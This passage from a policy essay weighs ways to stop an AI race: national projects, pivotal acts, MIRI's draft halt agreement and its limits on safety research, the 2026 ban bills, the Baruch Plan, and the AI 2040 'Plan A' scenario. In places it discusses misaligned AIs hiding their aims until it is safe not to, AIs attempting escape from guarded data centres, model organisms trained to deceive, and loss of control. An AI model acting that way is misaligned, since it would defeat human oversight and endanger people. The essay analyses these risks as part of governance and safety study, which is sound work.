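| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These are judgements, and Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which favours a halt, but they give fairly specific reasons. They list seven ways a national project could fail: it could lose its lead, let terrorists get dangerous AI, provoke a war, reach a technical limit, build a misaligned AI, fail to turn its AI into a decisive advantage, or fail politically, for instance by helping someone seize power. If the project had an independent 90 per cent chance of avoiding each failure, its chance of avoiding all seven would be about 48 per cent.

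Barnett and Scher suggest that such a project might be safer if it aimed at one strategic capability instead of superintelligence, because it could then keep its AI weaker. A weaker AI would reduce the danger of losing control, but rivals would still object to being at the mercy of that capability.

Threatened sabotage gets a better rating for loss of control because it slows development. But it requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, yet insecure enough for rival governments to watch and interfere. Delaney suggests that those who prefer this arrangement not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Limiting security this way would be worrying if a laboratory held a prototype of a controlling AI.

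States also have to notice a forbidden project and respond before it succeeds. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could gain time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 led countries to destroy warships. With such measures, the arrangement would look more like an arms treaty than a set of threats.

Sabotage also doesn't solve alignment. *Against racing to AGI* suggests it might even make misalignment worse, because each side would want AI that strongly favours its own country and polices its rivals. A controlling AI held by one state would fit that description quite well.

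### Can a coalition of democracies win?

In 2024 Dario Amodei proposed a version of the national project led by a coalition of democracies. The coalition would take the lead in AI by "scaling quickly" and restricting its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority but share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries might find it better to accept this offer than to compete. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently hold the position they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

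The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that this plan virtually guarantees that China will race too and that both sides will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects people to build human-level AI before they know how to control it. Neither country would then be in charge, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

Like Aguirre, Tegmark would develop tool AI instead. Each country would set safety standards for its own benefit, as it does for medicines. Developers of more powerful AI would have to show that the risk was below a set limit, as jet engine makers have to show a low failure rate. Once the United States and China had such standards, they could press other countries to adopt them.

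Tegmark and Amodei agree that AI might take over, but disagree about how likely this is if the democracies race. This matters because the chance of takeover can determine whether racing is better than sharing power. Suppose a government values winning alone at 1, sharing power with its rival at 0.5, and both defeat and an AI takeover at 0. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race that doesn't end in takeover, racing is better than sharing only if the chance of takeover is below 37.5 per cent. If it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, any risk of takeover makes sharing better.

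The values assigned to the outcomes matter as much as the probabilities. Someone who thinks that sharing power with China would lead to permanent authoritarian rule might value it at much less than 0.5, and so accept a greater risk of takeover. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suspects that this explains much of the disagreement. Tegmark is also too sure of how China would respond. Thezvi doubts that other states would treat superintelligence as a threat to their existence before it arrived.

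*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a debate in game theory about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Some researchers think the AI race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. If they are right, each government needs good evidence about what the other is doing, but the two don't need to like each other or share values. A secret project to build a controlling AI would make that evidence less reliable, even if its purpose was to end the race.

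### One decisive act

A company might also try to end the race by itself. Yudkowsky popularised the idea of a pivotal act, a single action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. In his best-known example, an AI builds microscopic machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used for training AI. He offered this to show how drastic the act would have to be, not as a plan.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that even intending to shut down competitors by force does harm. A company with this plan has to recruit people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as adversaries. Other organisations will be reluctant to cooperate with it, including on safety. As the company grows, its staff may start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they build a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them, so they may act rashly.

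Critch would prefer a process that many institutions take part in. A company with a powerful AI could show governments that the danger is real and help them enforce limits openly. This might also prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, but no single company would have imposed that outcome.

Yudkowsky thought at the time that this would be too slow or too weak. Once one developer can build a dangerous AI, less careful developers will soon be able to do the same, and he thought no AI weak enough to be obviously safe could stop them. The slow and patchy regulation of dangerous virology somewhat supports his pessimism about governments.

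Still, Critch's argument doesn't depend on governments being quick. If he is right about the effects of intending a pivotal act, a company that plans one makes it harder for governments to respond well and gives its rivals a reason to hurry or attack. Yudkowsky has since turned to governments. According to MIRI, in 2023 he called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Such bombing would also be sabotage, but under rules that everyone would know in advance.

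### Could rivals tell control from conquest?

Rivals might struggle to tell a prototype for control from a prototype for conquest, because the two would have many of the same abilities. Both have to find hidden sites, break into guarded computers and outwit people who resist. Tests might give rivals a clue, since it would be hard to explain why an AI police force was practising against missile submarines. But a controlling AI would have a legitimate reason to practise against military bases if some states run AI projects on them. Its owners could also change its instructions after the tests.

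*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how a state with powerful AI could reassure others through costly signals, which work because a state with bad intentions would be less willing to pay for them. There are four standard kinds:

- sunk costs, which the state pays at the start and can't recover;
- reducible costs, which it also pays at the start but can partly recover later;
- instalment costs, which it has to keep paying;
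- tied hands, which cost it something only if it breaks its promise.

For example, the state could pay for a permanent team of foreign observers, or make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. These signals might work in an ordinary dispute but are much weaker here, because the expense or embarrassment would probably not deter a state that expected to dominate the world.

Giving up the ability to attack would be more convincing. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses hardware that would prevent an AI from having certain capabilities. This could work well for an AI that designs medicines, but a controlling AI needs some of the most alarming capabilities to do its job.

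The AI's makers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its specification, the document that describes how they want it to behave. Delaney imagines a rule that the AI must never help the United States overthrow a foreign government, and must block any new AI that lacks the same rule. He thinks the United States might refuse to accept this limit. China would also have to verify that the AI really followed the rule, which is the alignment problem again. And a controlling AI can't respect sovereignty completely, because its job includes stopping governments that build dangerous AI.

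Openness would help with some of this. Foreign scientists could read the instructions, choose some of the tests, and watch for training that had nothing to do with AI control. But they would also learn how to build such an AI themselves. Another drawback, according to earlier research cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, is that a developer that knows too much about its rival's progress may spend less on safety. For instance, a government that learned from its inspectors that it was two months behind might skip three months of testing to get ahead. Ideally, inspectors would check the project's purpose and safety without learning how far along it is, though these are hard to separate.

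Shared ownership would reduce rivals' need to guess one another's intentions. If the AI acted only when both Washington and Beijing agreed, neither would have to trust the other's plans for it. But either government could then veto action against its own laboratories, and other countries might see the arrangement as a joint bid for dominance. Each partner would also have to stop the other from using what it had learned to build a second AI at home.

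Some researchers want to make coming second less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on developments that made the Cold War more stable. Missile submarines, for example, let each superpower retaliate after a first strike, so neither had to rush to launch. Similar resilience against AI would make a race less urgent and an attack on a rival's project less tempting. But a state that could withstand a rival's superintelligence could probably also withstand a rival's controlling AI, so that AI could police the state only with the state's consent.

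## What would a ban on superintelligence do to the research meant to end it?

States could agree that nobody may build superintelligence, instead of trying to withstand a rival's. Most supporters of a halt want it to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. But those researchers need chips, training runs and new ideas about AI, and a halt can't work without restricting all three. Under loose rules, people can advance capability and call it safety research, while under strict rules the halt may last for decades without researchers getting any closer to the knowledge needed to end it.

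### The most detailed draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement for such a halt for MIRI, with fifteen articles and a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in all other countries. Its main limits are on computation, because inspectors can measure that before anyone knows what a new AI will be able to do.

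| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
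| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so a small group could do minor experiments unobserved, but reaching the main limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would take about two years. That limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows, and Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times higher than the limit.

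Limits on computation wouldn't be enough by themselves, because better methods would let developers reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in three years one unmonitored H100 chip could do what takes 27 now. Some discoveries bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

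The agreement therefore restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the rules harder to verify. Four kinds are on the list:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capability of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation it needs;
- ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, or otherwise evade the limits;
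- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Officials would sort restricted research into "controlled" and "prohibited". Controlled projects could continue if they let the officials monitor and review them. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The list of approved methods would apply only to training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so it isn't a list of permitted research topics.

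An earlier draft, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same two categories but calls the stricter one "banned". Its Article VIII covers much more research. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI even slightly more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It has no list of approved methods.

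A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the system and could change the limits. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would sit above it, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body could also exempt activities that its director considered safe, even if they used more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues give safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples.

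### Five projects under the rules

The table applies the newer draft to five kinds of safety research.

| Project | Status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research on an existing model | Allowed | It becomes monitored if it needs a large cluster or a lot of training |
| A new oversight method that also makes training more efficient | Unclear | A dramatic gain in efficiency makes it restricted |
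| A model organism trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned | The technical body can exempt it, if neither power objects |
| A design for provably safe AI that doesn't use machine learning | Unclear | It becomes restricted if it looks likely to lead to superintelligence |
| Pure theory | Mostly allowed | It becomes restricted if it shows how to build more capable AI |

A ban would restrict interpretability research least. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the main limit, and researchers could keep studying them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, so a university group with that many chips could examine quite a large open model without an inspector. The researchers would have a problem only if they accidentally discovered something like a better way to train AI. Each country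 would have to set up a secure channel for reporting such discoveries, and the researchers might never be able to publish theirs.

The oversight method is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher trains one model to check another's reasoning step by step, and finds that the second model learns with 20 per cent less computation. That's hardly a dramatic reduction, but a tenfold one would be, and officials would have to decide about everything in between. Neither draft exempts research done for safety. RLHF would have been a difficult case, since it made models much more useful to people without improving all their abilities.

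The researcher also can't know how large the saving will be until she does the experiments. Even if officials then let her continue, she could use her method only in runs of up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations until they added it to the approved list. Under the earlier draft, even the 20 per cent saving would make her work restricted.

Training most model organisms takes far too little computation to reach the ban's limits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so teaching a bad habit to a model with 32 billion parameters, using ten million tokens, takes about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, or about 1/5,000 of the level that requires approval. The ban would affect research on faults that appear only in very large models or after very long training, and these may be the faults that a controlling AI would have.

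To study those, researchers would need an exemption. MIRI's *Summary* mentions specialised training runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes", but a highly capable model that researchers have deliberately taught to deceive people is neither narrow nor obviously safe. Smaller runs have a similar problem, because officials may pause any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations if the model behaves worryingly. Model organisms are meant to behave worryingly, so researchers and officials would have to agree in advance on how much of that behaviour to allow.

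The halt could block some of the alternatives to machine learning that people might hope to develop during it. Under the newer draft, researchers could work on a design without machine learning for as long as it seemed unlikely to lead to superintelligence. If it began to look promising, officials could restrict it, and a proof of its safety wouldn't automatically protect it. This is deliberate, because Scher and colleagues worry that other kinds of AI might need so few chips that the agreement couldn't contain them. Among the fields they might restrict later is connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, which Turchin would need for his human upload.

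Pure theory needs no chips, so the limits on computation don't affect it. Proofs about debate, for example, show how to supervise an AI, not how to build one, and nothing in the draft agreement obviously forbids them. It is less clear whether the draft allows theory that both a safe and a dangerous superintelligence might require, such as a way to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself. The draft gives officials no guidance on weighing the benefit of such work against the danger.

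The first article forbids states to develop superintelligence or even to "seek to develop" it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence here as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A strong controlling AI would probably qualify, however good its goals were. Taken literally, the article might forbid a government to design one, although Scher and colleagues expect the world to prepare for superintelligence during the halt.

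### How much research would the halt cost?

A ban would also deter people from research that it didn't formally restrict. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted research or worked in neighbouring fields, monitor where they were employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Article IX* of the earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It would also let an international agency monitor their whereabouts. Alignment is clearly a neighbouring field, so some people would prefer to work on something else, and others would avoid any project that might turn out to be restricted.

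A halt would also free a lot of people and chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, many of whom could lose their jobs. They suggest paying them to do harmless work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists. Governments could instead pay them to work on alignment and let them use some of the chips that had been training new models. That might more than make up for the researchers who left.

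The restrictions on research also prolong the halt by delaying the better methods that would make it unenforceable. Suppose the halt would last four years without the restrictions and 20 years with them. Even if the restrictions halved the speed of safety research, researchers would complete the equivalent of ten years of unrestricted work instead of four. If the restrictions extended the halt only to six years, researchers would complete the equivalent of three years, less than they would have without the restrictions.

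It's hard to say how well a research ban would work. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* suggests that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people, and that police and intelligence agencies could handle the rest. That figure is a guess, and the number left undeterred depends on how many people could make a useful discovery. It would be five if only the 5,000 people at the leading companies could, but 10,000 or more if anyone with a basic technical knowledge of AI could. The smaller number seems closer to the truth while progress requires huge experiments, but the ban is meant to stop progress that doesn't require them.

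### Could governments simply exempt safety research?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which Joy held up as a precedent, lets states develop, produce or keep germs and toxins only in types and quantities that protective or other peaceful purposes justify. A laboratory that makes vaccines may therefore keep some anthrax, but not tonnes of it. A similar rule for AI might allow model organisms and prototypes if their purpose was to make AI safe.

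The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research and did make some vaccines and medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspected the programme for years but learned its size only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

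The convention made this easy by providing no inspectors. An agreement like MIRI's would have plenty, so a laboratory with thousands of chips couldn't avoid inspection by claiming to do safety research. But the inspectors would still have to judge the purpose of what they saw. Biological inspectors can get a clue from the quantity of a germ, because a weapon needs far more of it than a vaccine does. Counting copies of an AI would help very little, since anyone who has one can make more.

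Even research with a protective purpose can alarm other countries. In the late 1990s the CIA built copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs and tested them, without live germs, to find out how well the design worked. American officials considered this defensive, but some experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that built a dangerous AI to learn how to stop others would have the same argument with its rivals, and would have to justify building something more dangerous.

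Governments could instead let the research continue in secret, as they did with nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information about producing atomic weapons "restricted data" unless a government commission decided that publication was safe. People call such information "born secret" because the rule applies even to a private citizen's own ideas. The MIRI draft has the opposite default and allows research unless it falls into a restricted category.

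"Prohibited" AI research would stop altogether, whereas "controlled" research could continue a bit like American bomb design, where scientists with security clearance kept working and could share their results with one another. If officials classed the oversight method as controlled, its inventor could at least explain it to other alignment researchers whom the officials trusted. This would preserve more safety research than a ban, but also more of the knowledge needed to build a dangerous AI.

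Atomic secrecy protected the American monopoly on the bomb for only a few years. Spies had already passed the design of an American bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949. The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs, and Britain then built its own. Countries that contributed to alignment research but couldn't see the results might similarly be tempted to build their own AI.

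In 1979 the American government invoked a secrecy rule to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb worked. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A law against publishing algorithms would raise the same question in a field with far more researchers and almost no habit of secrecy.

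Scher and colleagues also cite as a precedent the American government's limits on the spread of cryptography, which it treated as a military technology until 1996. This example is less encouraging than they suggest, because cryptography also protects ordinary people's messages and bank accounts. Officials held back a protective technology because they looked mainly at its military uses. Officials could make the same mistake with alignment research if they looked mainly at the capability gains from it.

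### How would the halt end?

An exit condition is what people must show before an interim restraint ends. The articles of the MIRI agreement don't contain one, and the agreement has no end date. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest four possible conditions:

- alignment researchers have solved relevant problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
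- there are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a cautious, globally monitored AI project exists.

They add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and other problems first.

Critics who would rather let AI development continue slowly, as in the rival plan *AI 2040: Plan A*, object that this doesn't solve the problem. The draft describes in detail how to count chips, but it covers "solving for" superintelligence only in a short list of topics. It also slows the research needed to meet the conditions. If the halt broke down after ten years, the world might have improved its inspections but made little progress on alignment methods.

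Defenders reply that the Executive Council can change the rules whenever its members agree, and must hold a review conference every three years. Developers could bring the council a safety case, and it could allow the next step if the case was convincing. On this view, writing detailed conditions now would be a mistake, because the people who judge the evidence will know much more than we do. The critics can answer that a council that approves one careful step after another would be carrying out the critics' own plan, so the two sides might as well discuss what those steps should be.

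The agreement does contain a procedure for ending the halt, as the defenders say, but it doesn't specify what evidence researchers should collect, and it could easily keep the halt in place even after a sound safety case is made. Suppose that each council member independently has a 70 per cent chance of accepting a sound safety case. Two members would both accept it 49 per cent of the time, and five would all accept it only 17 per cent of the time. Requiring every member to agree does give good protection against bad safety cases. If each member had a 20 per cent chance of accepting a bad one, two members would both accept it 4 per cent of the time, and five would almost never all accept it.

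The members' interests would differ, too. A country might reject even excellent evidence if it expected to lose a race, or accept poor evidence if it expected to win. A member could also leave the agreement with a year's notice, though it would have to give up its large chip clusters and the equipment for making advanced chips.

### Can anyone gather the evidence during a halt?

Researchers could make a lot of progress without breaking the limits. In Anthropic's August study, AI agents tested their remedies by training small models for about half an hour on a single chip. If that chip was an H100, all 1,601 attempts that the monitor examined would together have used fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Interpretability, most theory and most work with model organisms could also continue. If the field did this work well for ten years, it could build the track record that Scher and colleagues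 have in mind.

The agents ran on a much larger model in a data centre, which the draft agreement would permit as long as nobody was training a new AI there. Scher and colleagues considered this safe because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. METR has since found signs that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. If governments adopted the agreement now, they would probably have to control what existing models work on as well as the training of new ones, and inspectors couldn't do that just by counting chips.

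Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on automated alignment research anyway. They accept that it might work if companies were far more careful, but call it "an irresponsible gamble" because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use.

Agreement that the methods work on a superintelligence is much harder to reach. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that tests on weak systems can't settle the question, even a perfect record on the models permitted during a halt wouldn't be enough to end the halt. Researchers would need either a theory good enough to show that the results carry over to a superintelligence, or stronger models to test. If people insist on evidence from stronger models before allowing those models, the halt can never end.

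Whether this happens depends partly on when the halt begins. Researchers may keep studying whatever models already exist, including those far above the limit. The halt extends the prototype window if the best of these models are already inside it, but prevents researchers from reaching it if the models are still too weak. Starting later would give researchers better models to study but leave a smaller margin for error.

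The council could avoid this problem by raising the limit in small steps. It would then need evidence only that the next models were safe to study, not that a superintelligence would be. If it tripled the limit at every three-yearly review, it would need seven reviews, or 21 years, to get from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. It could go faster if its members agreed. The last of the four conditions would presumably require a step like this, because a globally monitored AI project would have to build something. That makes it a strange condition for lifting the restrictions, since the project could do little useful work until the council had lifted some of them.

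A halt could also end in a less orderly way. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they chose to build it, they would have to rely on whatever safety research existed at the time. This is a strong reason to exempt as much safety research as possible from the ban from the start, even for people who expect the halt to last.

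### The 2025 statement and the 2026 bills

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the best-known call for a ban, a statement much shorter than the MIRI draft. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

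The statement therefore sets conditions for lifting the ban, but includes no plan for meeting them. Since the ban would cover only superintelligence, scientists could presumably go on studying weaker systems. It is less clear whether they could build a prototype just short of superintelligence, and consensus might be hard to reach without one. Lifting the ban would also require public support, so even a flawless safety case wouldn't be enough if most people still didn't want the technology.

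Members of the British and American legislatures proposed bans in September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the non-profit ControlAI wrote the British one, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law. The British government would not support the bill but was considering narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

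ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, so nobody could lawfully run one even as a test. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* adds that the law would monitor and restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence and commit Britain to starting international negotiations. The treatment of precursors matters most for safety research. A prototype from which researchers could learn how a superintelligence would behave is almost certainly a precursor, while a small model organism probably isn't. For systems in between, the effect on research would depend largely on whether the authorities only monitored them or prohibited them too.

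In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it later that month. At the time of the announcement, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the bill's likely support as unclear. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

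The condition for ending the pause is fairly easy to meet, because a regulator can write rules and set up a process for reviewing models without anyone solving alignment. Safety researchers who needed advanced models might have to wait a year or two, and would then depend on what the rules allowed.

The permanent ban is a bigger obstacle, partly because its definition is so broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An automated safety researcher as good as a human expert might therefore be illegal, even if it worked in a closed laboratory and had no power over anything else. A prosecutor who read the definition literally might apply it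 to some models already on sale.

Scher and colleagues, like the signatories of the 2025 statement, want to prohibit superintelligence until people can build it safely. The American bill would prohibit it even after someone proved it safe. Under it, researchers could still work on alignment to make weaker systems safer, but if they learned enough to build a controlling AI, Congress would have to repeal the ban before anyone could lawfully switch it on.

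## Could prototypes be built inside an international agreement?

Governments could do dangerous AI research together, or let their rivals watch it, instead of banning it or leaving it to competing companies. Diplomats and physicists worked out a version of this idea for atomic energy in 1946.

### An authority that would do the dangerous work itself

In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked a panel of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the panel, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The result, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, came out in March.

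The consultants concluded that inspectors alone couldn't enforce a ban on atomic weapons. A uranium mine can supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. Every government would also want to be a little closer to a bomb than its rivals.

They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that produced material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as making radioactive isotopes for hospitals. Any uranium mine opened by anyone else would be against the rules, so inspectors wouldn't need to ask what it was for.

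Although the Authority was meant to get rid of atomic explosives, it would also do research on them. The consultants thought that inspectors who knew less than the people they policed would miss a new way of making a bomb. They also expected good scientists to prefer a research organisation to a police force. Much the same argument supports building prototypes of a controlling AI.

The consultants also proposed spreading the Authority's plants among many countries in case the agreement failed. If a government seized the plants on its territory, it would not gain a monopoly, and other countries would have some warning before it could make bombs.

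The scheme relied on a technical judgement about which activities were safe. The consultants hoped to "denature" plutonium by mixing in other isotopes, so that countries could use it in reactors but not easily in weapons. Denaturing turned out to protect much less than they had hoped. An agreement that allows AI up to a certain capability relies on a similar judgement, with far less established science to support it.

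### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but insisted that violators be punished swiftly and that no country be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted everyone to ban and destroy atomic bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto or let foreigners own and inspect its mines and plants.

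In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet support, the plan was never adopted.

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have helped. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected anything that stopped him. But the order of the steps was an obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its research while the Americans still had their bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. A country with a working prototype of a controlling AI would be in much the same position, so it may be easier to reach an agreement before anyone has built a prototype.

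### How Plan A would work

The most detailed recent plan of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, introduces a long scenario called Plan A, which it recommends but doesn't predict. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, is an unofficial summary.

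The two governments first take control of AI chips. They order the few companies that design and make chips to supply only licensed customers. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips and assume that a cheating government hides the other 1.5 per cent. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the initial cost in single-digit billions of dollars and the added cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent.

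Satellites could provide a partial check that doesn't depend on either side's records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one method among several. Satellite images can show that someone is building a huge data centre, but not what its chips are computing.

In the early 2030s, companies keep training and selling stronger AIs, but only up to a capability ceiling. Both countries raise this ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Regulators try to ensure that most progress comes from larger training runs, because they can count chips more easily than track new ideas. Other countries join as observers with little real power and in return get access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

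The ceiling on AI capability stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human experts at almost everything. During this pause, safety depends mainly on confining the AIs to guarded data centres and monitoring what they do.

The AIs then work on alignment, starting by helping to make AIs of their own level honest enough to do this research without faking it. Once people have good reason to trust them, enormous numbers of AIs work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Ideally, they would replace today's methods with a kind of AI that people can prove things about. If they don't succeed, the pause can continue indefinitely.

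In the scenario, people hand some powers around 2040 to AIs they are very confident are aligned. Alexander says these AIs would have the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected presidents and party leaders would still decide ordinary policy. If a leader tried to launch missiles for no reason, the AI would refuse. The AIs begin building superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is only to keep the story moving. If they thought they needed until 2100 to do it safely, he would let them take that long.

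### Plan A as a way to build prototypes

The AIs that receive these powers would amount to a controlling AI, though not a superintelligent one. Under Plan A, people would have studied systems of about the same capability for several years before relying on any of them. People who expect the first critical test to go wrong worry mainly about the difference between the prototype and the real system, and those years of study would greatly reduce it.

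It doesn't remove the difference altogether. An AI with authority over nuclear weapons has an opportunity it didn't have as a researcher in a guarded data centre. Kokotajlo warns that a clever, misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so even five years of good behaviour wouldn't prove that it was aligned.

The plan also assumes that AI as good as top human experts falls inside the prototype window. Alexander argues that these AIs would be similar enough to today's that current alignment methods would work fairly well, and that people could contain them if the methods failed. He accepts that the same containment wouldn't hold a superintelligence. If he is right, the pause lets researchers study a system for years without making it stronger, which is what they need most under the simple model of the prototype window. If AI becomes dangerous slightly below the level of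 top experts, the countries will have agreed to build AI that is past the dangerous level.

The number of AIs matters as well as their capability. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking 100 times as fast as people. In one year they could do 100 billion years' worth of human thinking, although not all of it would be useful. But if each one independently had a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying to escape, there would be about 1,000 attempts a year. Some critics think people would lose control of millions of such AIs whatever the rules were.

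These prototypes also have ordinary jobs. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work, and AI provides most of what people live on. A laboratory that switches off a prototype for behaving suspiciously loses some research, but a government that switched off every copy of a similar model in 2037 would shut down much of its economy. It would therefore be tempted to accept a reassuring explanation for the behaviour. Letting people use the AIs would reveal faults that a laboratory might miss, but those faults would have been easier to act on before everyone depended on the AIs.

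Regulators also have to decide repeatedly whether a higher ceiling is safe. Supporters of a halt point out that nobody yet knows how to write rules that reliably separate good safety cases from bad ones. The rule "Don't train stronger AI" is much easier to apply. Some of Plan A's authors concede this advantage and agree that Plan A carries more risk of scaling up too soon than a halt does.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't claim that Plan A is safe. In the interview, they put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

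### Why not wait longer?

Plan A schedules the most dangerous steps within ten years, even though researchers may need more time, mainly because the agreement might not last. Alexander cites the treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades but lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years. One of Plan A's authors estimates a 35 to 40 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within five years. If that risk stayed constant, the chance would be about 60 per cent within ten years and 85 per cent within 20.

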